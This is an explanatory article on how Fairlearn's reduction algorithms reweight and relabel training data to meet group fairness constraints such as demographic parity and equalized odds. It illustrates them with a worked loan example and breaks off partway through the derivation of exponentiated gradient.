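# Reduction-based methods for reducing group disparities in classifiers: how Fairlearn's algorithms work and how they are used

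## Group disparities in classifiers and the idea of a reduction

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. A binary classifier uses two categories, such as "repay" and "default" for loan applicants or "interview" and "no interview" for job applicants. A learning algorithm builds the model from past cases with known outcomes, and the model can affect different groups of people very differently even when nobody intended it. In *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that recommends patients for a high-risk care program and is less likely to select Black patients than white patients of similar health.

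Reductions are one family of methods for narrowing disparities between groups. A reduction retrains an ordinary learning algorithm on reweighted and relabeled data, without changing the algorithm itself, until its predictions meet a fairness constraint the user has chosen. Fairlearn, an open-source Python package that began at Microsoft, offers two reductions, ExponentiatedGradient and GridSearch.

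### A loan example

Suppose a lender holds records on 200 past loans, 100 to people in group A and 100 to people in group B. For each borrower the lender knows the home district, North or South, and whether the borrower repaid. (The records cover only people who got a loan. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, notes that lenders never observe default among the people they turned down, a real difficulty with credit data that the example ignores.)

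| | North, repaid | North, defaulted | South, repaid | South, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 68 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Group B | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The lender trains about the simplest learner there is. It counts who repaid and who defaulted in each district, and predicts the more common outcome for everybody who lives there. In the North 88 borrowers repaid and 22 defaulted, so the model approves. In the South the count is 42 against 48, so the model rejects. Run on the same 200 people, it produces these rates:

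| Rate | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (approved, out of everyone) | 80/100 = 80% | 30/100 = 30% | 50 points |
| True positive rate (approved, out of those who repaid) | 68/80 = 85% | 20/50 = 40% | 45 points |
| False positive rate (approved, out of those who defaulted) | 12/20 = 60% | 10/50 = 20% | 40 points |
| Error rate (wrong predictions, out of everyone) | 24/100 = 24% | 40/100 = 40% | 16 points |

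Group membership is the *sensitive feature* here, the attribute that defines the groups being compared. Much of the research literature calls this a "protected attribute", a term from anti-discrimination law. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* avoids that term and uses "sensitive" as a reminder to pay attention to the feature when assessing a model, without implying that the model must not use it. A *group disparity* is a difference between groups in a rate computed from the predictions, such as each figure in the last column. The *base classifier* is the ordinary learning algorithm underneath, which is the majority rule for each district in the example but might be logistic regression or boosted trees in practice.

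The four disparities measure different things. The groups are closest in error rate, but they differ in the kinds of errors. Group A's 24 errors are split evenly between loans that went bad and refusals of people who repaid, while 30 of group B's 40 errors are refusals of people who repaid. Even a model that made no errors would leave 30 points of the gap in selection rates, because 80 members of group A repaid and 50 members of group B did. Equal selection rates on these data therefore require some errors.

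### Why leaving out the sensitive feature is not enough

Hiding group membership from the learner would not have prevented the 50-point gap in the example, because the learner was never given it. The gap arose because the learner used district, and most of group A lives in the North while most of group B lives in the South.

If the lender adds group membership as an input, the majority rule works on four cells instead of two. It now also approves group A in the South (12 repaid, 8 defaulted) and still rejects group B there. The selection rates become 100% and 30%, and the overall error rate falls from 32% to 30%. So in these data, leaving the sensitive feature out narrows the gap from 70 points to 50 and lowers accuracy by two points.

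Real features often act as proxies, as the district does. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* gives an example from the United States, where a model without race among its inputs will still pick it up from ZIP code and other features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on proxies in lending models, also lists surnames and occupations. Combinations of features can be proxies too, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions browsing history as one that reveals gender.

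Jann Spiess and Talia Gillis tested the remedy of excluding race on mortgage records from Boston in 1990. Savchuk (2019) reports in *Big Data and Racial Bias* that their model predicted different default rates for white, Black and Hispanic borrowers, and that leaving out race did not narrow those differences at all. They then removed the ten other factors that correlated most with race, such as education level and property type, and the gap shrank only slightly. Spiess and Gillis had simulated the default probabilities from the interest rates people paid, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about actual borrowers, but the experiment shows that their model could rebuild a racial pattern from the remaining inputs. Gillis later called the belief that excluding inputs makes an algorithm non-discriminatory "the input fallacy", and argued that regulators should test the outcomes of lending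 models instead.

Deleting features until the rest no longer predict the group is usually not viable, for two reasons given in *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook chapter. Several features that each predict the group weakly may predict it well together, and nobody can foresee all such patterns. The same features also carry information about the outcome, so deleting them can make the model substantially worse.

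If the lender also deletes the sensitive feature from its records, it can hardly check how the model affects each group. Excluding the feature from the model's inputs may also do harm. Spiess argues that where a group historically had little access to credit, its members' credit scores may understate how reliable they are, and a model that uses group membership can give those scores less weight. In the loan example, using group membership widened the gap. Whether it widens or narrows the gap depends on the data, which is a reason to constrain the predictions themselves.

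### Sample weights and the reduction

Many learning algorithms accept a *sample weight* for each row of data, a number that sets how much a mistake on that row counts. A row with weight 2 counts as much as two identical rows with weight 1. A reduction uses these weights to influence the model an algorithm learns without changing the algorithm itself.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives each row two costs, one for predicting 1 (approve) and one for predicting 0 (reject). In ordinary training, a wrong prediction has a cost of 1 and a right one has a cost of 0. To bring the selection rates closer together, the lender subtracts 0.25 from the cost of approving anyone in group B and adds 0.25 to the cost of approving anyone in group A. An ordinary learner can't take a pair of costs as input, but only the difference between them matters,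 so the method converts each pair into a label (the prediction with the lower cost) and a weight (the size of the difference).

| Row | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Label for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 0.25 | 1 | repaid | 0.75 |
| Group A, defaulted | 1.25 | 0 | defaulted | 1.25 |
| Group B, repaid | −0.25 | 1 | repaid | 1.25 |
| Group B, defaulted | 0.75 | 0 | defaulted | 0.75 |

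The lender applies the same majority rule to these rows, and the rule still has no access to group membership. In the South, the weight on "repaid" is now 30 × 1.25 + 12 × 0.75 = 46.5, and the weight on "defaulted" is 40 × 0.75 + 8 × 1.25 = 40. The rule therefore approves the South as well as the North, which means all 200 people are approved. The gap in selection rates falls from 50 points to zero, while the error rate rises from 32% to 35%.

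A larger adjustment also changes some labels. If approving a member of group B earns a credit of 1.5, then approving a group B borrower who defaulted has a penalty of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while rejecting that borrower has a penalty of 0. Approval has the lower penalty by 0.5, so the learner receives the row labeled "repaid" with weight 0.5. This changes only the training copy, not the lender's records.

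Approving everyone is a crude solution, and the lender could have reached it by deleting the district, the model's only input. With dozens of inputs the two approaches differ, because a reduction keeps every feature and changes only how heavily each mistake counts in training. A reduction can also shrink the gap without closing it. If the lender will tolerate a 10-point gap in selection rates, no majority rule on two districts produces that gap, but the lender can use the approve-everyone model with probability 0.8 and the original model with probability 0.2. This yields selection rates of 96% and 86% and an expected error rate of 34.4%. Such a mixture is called a *randomized classifier*, and the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues returns a classifier of this kind.

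In a real run, adjustments like the 0.25 come from Lagrange multipliers, numbers that set how heavily training penalizes a violation of each constraint. ExponentiatedGradient revises these multipliers automatically after each retraining. The method is called a "reduction" because it turns a problem with fairness constraints into a series of ordinary weighted problems that existing software can solve.

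### Before, during and after training

Software can reduce a disparity before, during or after training. Preprocessing methods alter the data before training; Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover, for instance, transforms the inputs so that they no longer correlate with the sensitive feature. Other methods impose a fairness constraint on the learner during training. Postprocessing methods keep the trained model but change its decisions, usually by setting a separate score threshold for each group. Most research has been on methods used during training. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, counted 212 that intervene during training, 123 before it and 56 after it, with some publications in more than one category.

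Reductions act during training but treat the learner as a black box, which was new in 2018. Earlier methods that built a fairness definition into training were tied to particular families of classifiers, such as support vector machines, and often enforced only a weakened form of the definition. According to Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide, the base classifier in a reduction needs only a method to fit the model, a method to predict, and support for sample weights. The wrapper around the learner needs the sensitive feature during training, but the finished model can make predictions without it. Postprocessing with group thresholds needs the feature for every new applicant.

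Like preprocessing, a reduction edits the data and passes them to an unmodified learner. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* concedes that the line between the categories is not always clear, and places data resampling on both sides of it. But preprocessing methods typically transform the data once, in the hope that any learner will then produce a fair model, whereas a reduction measures the disparity in the model it has just trained, changes the weights and trains again.

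### From the 2017 workshop paper to Fairlearn

Alekh Agarwal, Alina Beygelzimer, Miroslav Dudík, John Langford and Hanna Wallach presented a preliminary version of the method at the 2017 FAT/ML workshop on fairness in machine learning and the full paper at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning. Beygelzimer worked at Yahoo Research and the other four at Microsoft Research, both in New York.

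Dudík started the Python package in 2018 to accompany the paper, according to Fairlearn's *About Us*. The project was small at first. The release list on piwheels' *fairlearn* page shows version 0.2.0 in June 2018 and no further release until November 2019. By then, contributors from Microsoft's Azure machine learning group had joined. Microsoft's white paper *Fairlearn* (2020) presented a toolkit with two components, an interactive dashboard for inspecting models and a set of mitigation algorithms. The dashboard has since moved to a separate Microsoft toolbox. Meanwhile, Dudík and Wallach had tried to bring the research into industry and learned that practitioners seldom needed to mitigate a binary classifier but often needed to measure disparities, so assessment tools became a central part of the package.

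Fairlearn left Microsoft's governance in 2021 and is now a community project with nine maintainers, including Dudík. The current release is version 0.14.0, from June 2026. The changes listed in Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* notes are mostly maintenance, such as support for Python 3.13 and SciPy 1.16. Maintenance matters in this field because many tools go inactive early. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 fairness tools on GitHub and found that 53% became inactive within their first three years. AIF360, a comparable toolkit with more methods, had its latest release in April 2024, according to a comparison Fairlearn published in June 2026.

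### Fairlearn's warning about its own algorithms

Each algorithm listed in Fairlearn's *Mitigations* guide comes with mathematical guarantees about how close it can bring some metric to zero, but the guide cautions that "this does not mean that the results are fair."

The loan example shows how that can happen. The model that approves everyone gives both groups a selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate of 100%, so three of the four disparities vanish. The fourth, the gap in error rates, grows from 16 points to 30, because the error rates are now 20% and 50%. Half the borrowers in group B receive a loan and default on it. Whether this treats group B better than refusing 70 of its borrowers depends on how defaults and refusals affect borrowers, which none of the four rates measures.

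Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* takes another example from a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. A company selects applicants from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen hires do worse on the job, which gives their group a bad track record. Faulty labels are a separate problem. If a hiring model learns to predict job reviews written by biased managers, it can look accurate for women and still underrate them. Reweighting toward equal error rates will not reveal this, because the errors are measured against the managers' reviews. Weerts and colleagues accept that the right response may sometimes be to argue against deploying the system at all.

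## Which fairness criteria can be written as constraints

The adjustments of 0.25 in the loan example were meant to equalize selection rates. The same retraining works for any criterion that a user can write as linear inequalities on averages of the predictions. Most well-known group criteria have that form. Exceptions include calibration and predictive parity, which require a prediction to mean the same thing in every group.

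### The general form

Agarwal and colleagues write the constraints as

Mμ(h) ≤ c

where h is the classifier. It takes a person's features X and returns 1 or 0. Each record also has a sensitive feature A and a true outcome Y. The other symbols mean the following.

- μ(h) is a list of averages. Each has the form μⱼ(h) = E[gⱼ(X, A, Y, h(X)) ∣ event j], the mean of some quantity gⱼ between 0 and 1 over the records that satisfy a condition, the "event". If gⱼ is the prediction h(X) and the event is "A = a", the average is the selection rate of group a.
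- M is a matrix with one row per constraint and one column per average. Its entries are the multiples of the averages that each constraint adds or subtracts.
- c is a list of limits, one per constraint. A limit of zero permits no violation, and a positive limit permits a small one.

In an example from Fairlearn's user guide, a classifier selects three of the five people in group a and one of the five in group b. The selection rates are 60% and 20%, against 40% overall, so μ(h) is the list (0.6, 0.2, 0.4). Demographic parity requires each group's rate to equal the overall rate. Each row can only set an upper limit, so each equality takes two rows.

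| Constraint | Row of M (a, b, overall) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Group a is not above the overall rate | 1, 0, −1 | 0.2 |
| Group a is not below the overall rate | −1, 0, 1 | −0.2 |
| Group b is not above the overall rate | 0, 1, −1 | −0.2 |
| Group b is not below the overall rate | 0, −1, 1 | 0.2 |

If every limit in c is zero, the classifier violates the first and last constraints by 0.2 each. The calculation does not use the true outcomes, because demographic parity does not depend on them. In training, each of the four constraints has its own Lagrange multiplier.

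### Why calibration and predictive parity do not fit

In this form, the quantity gⱼ may depend on the classifier's prediction, but the event may not. Predictive parity breaks this rule because its event includes the prediction h(X). It requires that, among the people a model approves, the same share repays in every group, so that P[Y = 1 ∣ h(X) = 1, A = a] is equal for all a. Calibration also conditions on the model's output, since it requires that, among people with the same score, the same share repays in every group.

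In the loan example, group B has 100 applicants, so each approval adds exactly 1/100 to the group's selection rate, whoever else the model approves. The reduction can therefore attach a fixed weight to approving each borrower, which is all an ordinary weighted learner can use. For predictive parity, the denominator is the number of people approved, which changes with the model. One more approved defaulter lowers the repayment share much more if the model approves ten people than if it approves a hundred, so no fixed weight per row can capture the effect.

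Randomized classifiers have the same problem. Suppose the lender uses the original model half the time and the approve-everyone model the other half. In group B, the original model approves 30 people, of whom 20 repay, and the other model approves 100, of whom 50 repay. The mixture's selection rate is 65%, the average of 30% and 100%. The repayment shares among approved borrowers are 66.7% and 50%, which average 58.3%, but the mixture approves 65 people in expectation and 35 of them repay, a share of 53.8%. The reduction relies on a mixture's rate being the weighted average of its models' rates, which is not true of the repayment share.

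A fixed floor on the repayment rate among approved borrowers can be written in this form. "At least 70% of approved borrowers in each group repay" means that the share of each group that is both approved and repays is at least 0.7 times the share approved. Both shares are averages that condition only on group membership. Equal repayment rates across groups still can't be written this way, because the common rate isn't known in advance and replacing 0.7 with an unknown makes the inequality nonlinear. Fairlearn has no ready-made constraint for a fixed floor, so a user would have to write one.

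### The criteria Fairlearn supports

Fairlearn's two reductions accept six criteria. The formulas hold for every group a.

| Criterion | Formula | Inequalities for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P[h(X) = 1 ∣ A = a] = P[h(X) = 1] | 4 |
| True positive rate parity | P[h(X) = 1 ∣ A = a, Y = 1] = P[h(X) = 1 ∣ Y = 1] | 4 |
| False positive rate parity | P[h(X) = 1 ∣ A = a, Y = 0] = P[h(X) = 1 ∣ Y = 0] | 4 |
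| Equalized odds | P[h(X) = 1 ∣ A = a, Y = y] = P[h(X) = 1 ∣ Y = y] for y = 0 and y = 1 | 8 |
| Error rate parity | P[h(X) ≠ Y ∣ A = a] = P[h(X) ≠ Y] | 4 |
| Bounded group loss | E[loss(Y, h(X)) ∣ A = a] ≤ ζ | 2 |

The five parity criteria share one template, named UtilityParity in the software. Each record has a "utility", and within each event, the mean utility of every group must match the overall mean for that event. The utility is usually the prediction itself. For error rate parity, it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so a higher mean utility means a higher error rate. True positive rate parity is also called "equal opportunity", according to Fairlearn's reference pages for the reductions.

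Equalized odds was introduced to fix two problems with demographic parity. Demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier on data like the lender's, and it allows a company to hire carefully from one group and carelessly from the other. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group. Equalized odds also rules out a classifier that predicts accurately for one group and randomly for the other.

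The user guide applies equalized odds to another set of ten records. Group a has a true positive rate of 75% and group b one of 33%, while the false positive rates are 0% and 50%. The two gaps run in opposite directions. Selecting more people from group b across the board would narrow the first and widen the second, so the reduction has to treat people with positive and negative outcomes separately. (Only three of the ten records have a negative outcome, and a single prediction accounts for the whole 50%.)

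Bounded group loss sets a ceiling ζ on the average loss in each group, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It does not compare groups with each other. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, prefer it to requiring equal losses because it does not force performance in every group down to the level of the group that is hardest to predict. In the loan example, the error rates are 24% in group A and 40% in the other group. A model could reach error rate parity by making 16 more mistakes in group A, but those mistakes would not help it meet a ceiling on each group's loss.

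The three authors also propose using the ceiling as a diagnostic. If no model gets below it for some group, the remedy is more data on that group or more informative features. In the lender's case, the four possible rules based on two districts have error rates of 40%, 50%, 50% and 60% in group B. No rule or mixture of rules can meet a ceiling of 35%, so the lender needs to know something about borrowers besides their district.

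### What a difference bound allows

Users rarely demand exact parity. Fairlearn's difference_bound argument replaces the zeros in c with a tolerance d, which defaults to 0.01 according to Fairlearn's reference page for UtilityParity. The bound limits how far each group's rate may be from the overall rate, so it limits the differences between groups only indirectly.

In the first ten-record example, the classifier already satisfies a difference_bound of 0.2, even though the gap between the groups is 40 points, because group a is 20 points above the overall rate and group b is 20 points below it. In general, if no group is more than d from the overall rate, two groups can be at most 2d apart. A user who wants a gap of no more than 10 points should therefore set difference_bound to 0.05.

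With two groups, the largest permitted gap is d divided by the larger group's share of the records, which is 2d for an even split and about 1.1d for a split of 90 to 10. This is because the overall rate is a weighted average and so lies closer to the larger group's rate. If group a makes up a share p of the records, its rate differs from the overall rate by (1 − p) times the gap, and group b's rate differs by p times the gap. With three or more groups, unequal sizes may not lower the limit, because a large group with a rate in the middle can keep the overall rate close to its own while the rates of two small groups lie almost 2d apart. For true positive rate parity, the relevant shares are those among people with a positive outcome.

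### Ratio bounds and the four-fifths rule

A user can set a ratio instead. With ratio_bound equal to r, the constraint is

r ≤ (rate of group a) / (overall rate) ≤ 1/r

for every group. This is still linear, because multiplying through by the overall rate gives two inequalities with no division in them. In the ten-record example with r = 0.9, group a exceeds its upper limit by 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14, and group b falls short of its lower limit by 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16. An optional ratio_bound_slack loosens both limits by a fixed amount. A single constraint cannot combine a ratio bound with a difference bound.

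The ratio version resembles the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which each race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. But Fairlearn compares each group's rate with the overall rate, so setting ratio_bound to 0.8 is too weak to guarantee that the rule is met. Suppose an employer selects 200 of 400 applicants from one group and 160 of 500 from another. The rates are 50% and 32%, and the overall rate is 40%. Both groups are within Fairlearn's limits, since 32/40 is 0.8 and 50/40 is 1/0.8, yet the lower rate is only 64% of the higher one. A ratio_bound of r allows one group's rate to be as low as r² times another's, so a ratio_bound of 0.9 (which gives 0.81) is enough to satisfy the rule on the training data, provided the slack is zero.

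Differences and ratios diverge most when selection is rare. If a firm hires 2% of applicants from one group and 1% from another group of equal size, each rate is half a percentage point from the overall rate. That is well inside Fairlearn's default difference bound of 0.01, although applicants in the second group are half as likely to be hired. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, conclude from analysis and experiments that ratios are the better choice unless the application gives a specific reason to use differences. Fairlearn still uses a difference bound by default, and its reference page gives backwards compatibility as the reason for the bound's value.

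### Control features and intersecting groups

A control feature C divides the data into strata, and the constraint then applies within each stratum but not between strata. Demographic parity becomes

P[h(X) = 1 ∣ A = a, C = c] = P[h(X) = 1 ∣ C = c]

for every group a and every value c. The other parity criteria change in the same way. The user guide's example is a lender that controls for income, on the grounds that people with higher incomes are more likely to repay. The guide advises caution, because income is itself correlated with race and gender for historical reasons.

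With a control feature, a model can satisfy a constraint despite a large overall gap between groups. In the loan data, if the lender controls for district, the original model satisfies demographic parity exactly, because it approves everyone in the North and nobody in the South, regardless of group. The groups' overall approval rates still differ by 50 percentage points, but the constraint no longer limits that difference. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether district is a legitimate reason to treat applicants differently, which is not a mathematical question.

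Separate demographic parity constraints on sex and race can both hold while selection rates differ between combinations of the two. A model that approves all the men of one race, all the women of another and nobody else may have a selection rate of 50% for each sex and each race, but its rate is 100% for two of the four combinations and 0% for the other two. According to Fairlearn's FAQ, its mitigation methods accept several sensitive features at once, as well as features with more than two values. The software then treats each combination as a separate group, which means more constraints on smaller groups. Two sexes and five racial categories make ten groups, with 20 inequalities for demographic parity and 40 for equalized odds.

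### Criteria that conflict

The general form lets a user combine two criteria by stacking their rows into one matrix. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this, but add that their guarantees become vacuous if the criteria contradict each other.

Demographic parity and equalized odds show what happens. A group's selection rate is its true positive rate times the share of the group that repays, plus its false positive rate times the share that defaults. Under equalized odds both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), so the gap in their selection rates is

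(TPR − FPR) × (difference in repayment shares)

In the loan data, 80% of group A and 50% of group B repaid, so the gap in approval rates is 0.3 × (TPR − FPR). It is zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means the model approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers. Approving everyone meets this condition, which is why it closed three of the four gaps in the loan example. If the lender also requires equal error rates across the groups, approving everyone is ruled out too. The only classifiers left approve half of the repayers and half of the defaulters in each group, which is no better than tossing a coin for every applicant.

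The constraints therefore leave only useless classifiers, and a guarantee of nearly matching the best of them has little value. Adding a tolerance allows more useful ones. For example, if equalized odds holds exactly and the lender accepts a 10-point gap in selection rates, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by up to 33 points.

### Scores instead of yes-or-no predictions

Many institutions want a model to give them a score, such as a predicted grade average or a risk of default, rather than a yes-or-no answer. A person then uses the score to decide. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu extend the reduction to such predictions. They note that practitioners often resist tools that recommend a decision, because these limit their autonomy.

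Demographic parity for scores, which they call statistical parity, requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group:

P[f(X) ≥ z ∣ A = a] = P[f(X) ≥ z]

for every group a and every threshold z between 0 and 1, where f(X) is the score. Equal average scores would not be enough, because one group's scores might cluster in the middle while the other's lie at the extremes. If the criterion holds, a decision-maker can choose any single cutoff and the resulting decisions will satisfy demographic parity.

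There are infinitely many thresholds between 0 and 1, and therefore infinitely many constraints. The method replaces them with a grid of N evenly spaced thresholds. At each threshold z, the task is to predict whether the score is at least z, which is again classification under constraints. The method permits only loss functions that change gradually with the score, so rounding changes the loss of any prediction by at most 1/N. Ten thresholds and two groups give 40 inequalities. A separate tolerance for each group limits the largest difference between that group's cumulative distribution of scores and the overall one. This largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

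Bounded group loss is much simpler to enforce on scores. It needs one inequality per group, and the method only has to reweight the groups and minimize the ordinary loss again. It is the only regression constraint that Fairlearn's user guide lists, and the package's list of constraints does not include statistical parity for scores. The user chooses squared or absolute loss and a range of values, and the software clips values outside that range.

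### Several classes and several criteria at once

Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend the reduction to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as a low, middle or high admission score. Their version of demographic parity requires the classifier to predict each class at the same rate in every group, so nobody has to choose one class as the favorable one. Their version of equalized odds requires equal rates among people who share a true class, and "Combined Parity" imposes both criteria. With two groups and three classes, these need 12, 36 and 48 inequalities respectively.

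The generalized method also changes the training step. For each row, it computes a number for each class, relabels the row with the class that has the highest number, and uses the largest absolute value as the weight, whereas the original method compares two costs per row. The rest of the procedure, including the final randomized classifier, stays close to the original, and the code extends Fairlearn's implementation.

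The evaluation used seven multi-class data sets and three binary ones, with logistic regression as the main base classifier and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. The baselines were plain logistic regression and two earlier multi-class methods: DEMV, which resamples the data before training, and Blackbox, which adjusts a trained model's predictions. Each multi-class data set was paired with three measures of disparity. In 90.5% of these pairings, at least one version of the new method achieved a better balance than plain logistic regression between disparity and the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight here).

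The benefit varies widely across data sets. On law school admissions, the version with demographic parity cut the gap in predicted class rates between men and women from 0.083 to 0.018, and accuracy rose slightly, from 66.6% to 67.3%. On data about crime in US communities, it cut the gap from 0.382 to 0.193, but accuracy fell from 47.4% to 34.3%. The wine-quality results deserve little weight because the groups are types of wine, and logistic regression's accuracy was 45.4%, barely above the 45.3% from always predicting the most common class.

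The new method had mixed results against the earlier ones. DEMV had a better overall trade-off than two of the three new versions, but not than the one that used equalized odds. DEMV outperformed the other methods when the base classifier was a random forest, and the new method did so with XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. Blackbox did so badly that it is a poor baseline. On data about contraceptive choice, it more than tripled a gap it was designed to close, from 0.217 to 0.687.

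The binary data sets allow a direct test of imposing two criteria together, because the single-criterion versions are the same as the original ExponentiatedGradient on those data sets. The table gives averages on Adult, where the task is to predict high incomes and the sensitive feature is sex. The third column is the largest gap between the sexes in the share of correct predictions within one true class.

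| Method | Gap in selection rates | Gap within a true class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.185 | 0.140 | 83.6% |
| Demographic parity only | 0.018 | 0.269 | 81.7% |
| Equalized odds only | 0.095 | 0.042 | 82.2% |
| Both criteria | 0.077 | 0.119 | 82.9% |

Enforcing demographic parity alone nearly doubled the other gap, which shows how the two criteria can conflict. Imposing both avoided that but left most of the gap within a true class. Boubekraoui and colleagues recommend the combination for its consistency, since it reduced every measure of disparity on all three binary data sets, but the advantage looks small in their own figures. On COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, equalized odds alone produced smaller gaps than the combination on both measures in the table, and on German Credit, demographic parity alone did. Most of these differences are well within the variation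 between test sets.

Training took about 10 seconds with one criterion, 6 seconds with both, and 2 seconds for plain logistic regression. The paper leaves intersecting groups to future work.

Fairlearn itself still does not offer the parity criteria for more than two classes. According to the current version's FAQ, both reductions support bounded group loss in any supervised problem, including multi-class classification. But according to the reference pages, UtilityParity assumes labels of 0 and 1, and ExponentiatedGradient requires them for classification. The built-in zero-one loss also clips labels and predictions to the range from 0 to 1 before taking their absolute difference, so if a user codes three classes as 0, 1 and 2, confusing class 1 with class 2 gives a loss of zero. The user would have to supply a suitable loss or use the separate code that Boubekraoui and colleagues released.

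## How exponentiated gradient retrains the base classifier

ExponentiatedGradient searches for the most accurate classifier that satisfies a criterion of the form Mμ(h) ≤ c. It retrains the base classifier in rounds and returns a mixture of the resulting models.

### Why the method searches over mixtures

The lender's learner can produce only four models, because there are two districts and it either approves or rejects each of them.

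| Model | Error rate | Selection rate of A minus that of B |
|---|---|---|
| Approve nobody | 65% | 0 points |
| Approve the North only | 32% | 50 points |
| Approve the South only | 68% | −50 points |
| Approve everyone | 35% | 0 points |

Suppose the lender again tolerates a 10-point gap, which for two equal groups means a difference_bound of 0.05. The best single model within that limit approves everyone and has a 35% error rate, compared with 34.4% for the mixture from the first section (80% approve-everyone, 20% North-only).

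Mixtures also make the problem easier to solve. If Q(h) is the probability of using model h, then

err(Q) = Σ Q(h) err(h)  and  μ(Q) = Σ Q(h) μ(h)

The function being minimized and the constraints are both linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. But the program has one unknown probability for every model the learner could produce. That is four for the lender but an enormous number for logistic regression with dozens of inputs.

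Most of those probabilities can be zero. A solvable linear program of this kind with K constraints has an optimal solution that uses at most K + 1 models, so five models are enough for demographic parity with two groups. The algorithm has to find a few useful models without listing the rest.

### The Lagrangian and the game

The method moves the constraints into the objective and puts a price on each. The result is the Lagrangian,

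L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ (γₖ(Q) − cₖ)

where γₖ(Q) is the left-hand side of constraint k (row k of M times μ(Q), computed on the training data), cₖ is its limit, and λₖ ≥ 0 is its Lagrange multiplier. A mixture that exceeds a limit pays λₖ times the excess. A mixture that stays below the limit earns a credit.

In the loan example, the North-only model selects 55% of all borrowers, so group A is 25 points above the overall rate and group B is 25 points below it. Both gaps exceed the 5-point limit by 20 points. If these two constraints have the same multiplier λ and the other two have a multiplier of zero, the North-only model has L = 0.32 + 0.4λ and the approve-everyone model has L = 0.35 − 0.1λ. Both equal 0.344 at λ = 0.06. The North-only model has the lower L when λ is below 0.06, and the approve-everyone model has the lower L when λ is above it.

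Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. A learner chooses the mixture Q to make L small, and an opponent chooses the multipliers λ to make it large. If the mixture violates a constraint, the opponent can increase L by raising that constraint's multiplier. The solution is a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. For the lender, the saddle point consists of multipliers of 0.06 and the mixture of 20% and 80%. L is 0.344 there, which is the error rate of the best permitted mixture.

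Without mixtures there would be no saddle point. If the learner had to commit to a single model first, the best it could guarantee would be 0.35, but if the opponent committed first, the learner could always reach 0.344 or lower. Mixtures make the objective linear in both Q and λ, which removes the advantage of moving second. Linearity also explains why no single setting of the multipliers is enough, since the two models tie when the multiplier is 0.06 and the multipliers don't determine how often to use each.

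The sum of the multipliers at the saddle point is the rate at which the best possible error rate falls as the lender's limit rises. Here the sum is 0.12, so raising the limit from 5 points to 6 would lower the best possible error rate by 0.12 points, from 34.4% to 34.28%.

A cap B limits the sum of the multipliers. Without it, the opponent could make L infinite whenever a mixture broke a constraint even slightly. But if B is too low, the opponent can't penalize violations enough. If B were below 0.12, the lender's learner would choose the North-only model in every round and the gap would stay at 50 points.

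### The algorithm step by step

The user supplies the cap B, a target gap ν that determines when the algorithm stops, and a step size η. The algorithm keeps a score θₖ for each constraint and starts every score at zero. Each round has five steps.

1. **Set the multipliers.** The scores become multipliers through λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)). The exponential keeps every multiplier positive, and the division keeps their sum below B. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary constraint that nobody can violate. It absorbs whatever part of B the real constraints don't need, so the multipliers can all shrink toward zero when the constraints hold easily.
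2. **Train one model.** The base classifier runs once on data whose weights and labels reflect the current multipliers. The best response to fixed multipliers can always be a single model, because L is linear in Q.
3. **Average.** The current mixture Q̂ gives equal probability to the model from each round so far, and λ̂ is the average of the multipliers so far.
4. **Test whether to stop.** The algorithm computes how much each player could still gain against the other's average. For the opponent, the best alternative is zero everywhere if Q̂ satisfies all the constraints, and otherwise the whole of B on the constraint that Q̂ exceeds most. Finding the learner's best alternative takes a second training run, this time with the multipliers λ̂. If the larger of the two gains is at most ν, the algorithm returns Q̂.
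5. **Update the scores.** Each θₖ increases by η(γₖ(hₜ) − cₖ), where hₜ is the model from step 2. A constraint that the new model exceeds gets a higher score, and one with room to spare gets a lower score.

The method is called "exponentiated gradient" because adding to a score multiplies its exponential. Without the gradual change, the learner could alternate forever between two models. Suppose B = 1 and the opponent made its best reply to the latest model in every round. It would answer the North-only model with a multiplier of 1 on a violated constraint, and the learner would approve everyone. The constraints would then hold, so the opponent would drop all penalties to zero, and the learner would return to the North-only model. The average of these two models has a gap of 25 points.

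### From multipliers to weights and labels

Step 2 needs a cost for each possible prediction on each row. For demographic parity, let λₐ be the multiplier on group a's upper limit minus the multiplier on its lower limit. This is the group's net multiplier. The part of the Lagrangian that depends on the model is then

err(h) + Σₐ λₐ (selection rate of group a − overall selection rate)

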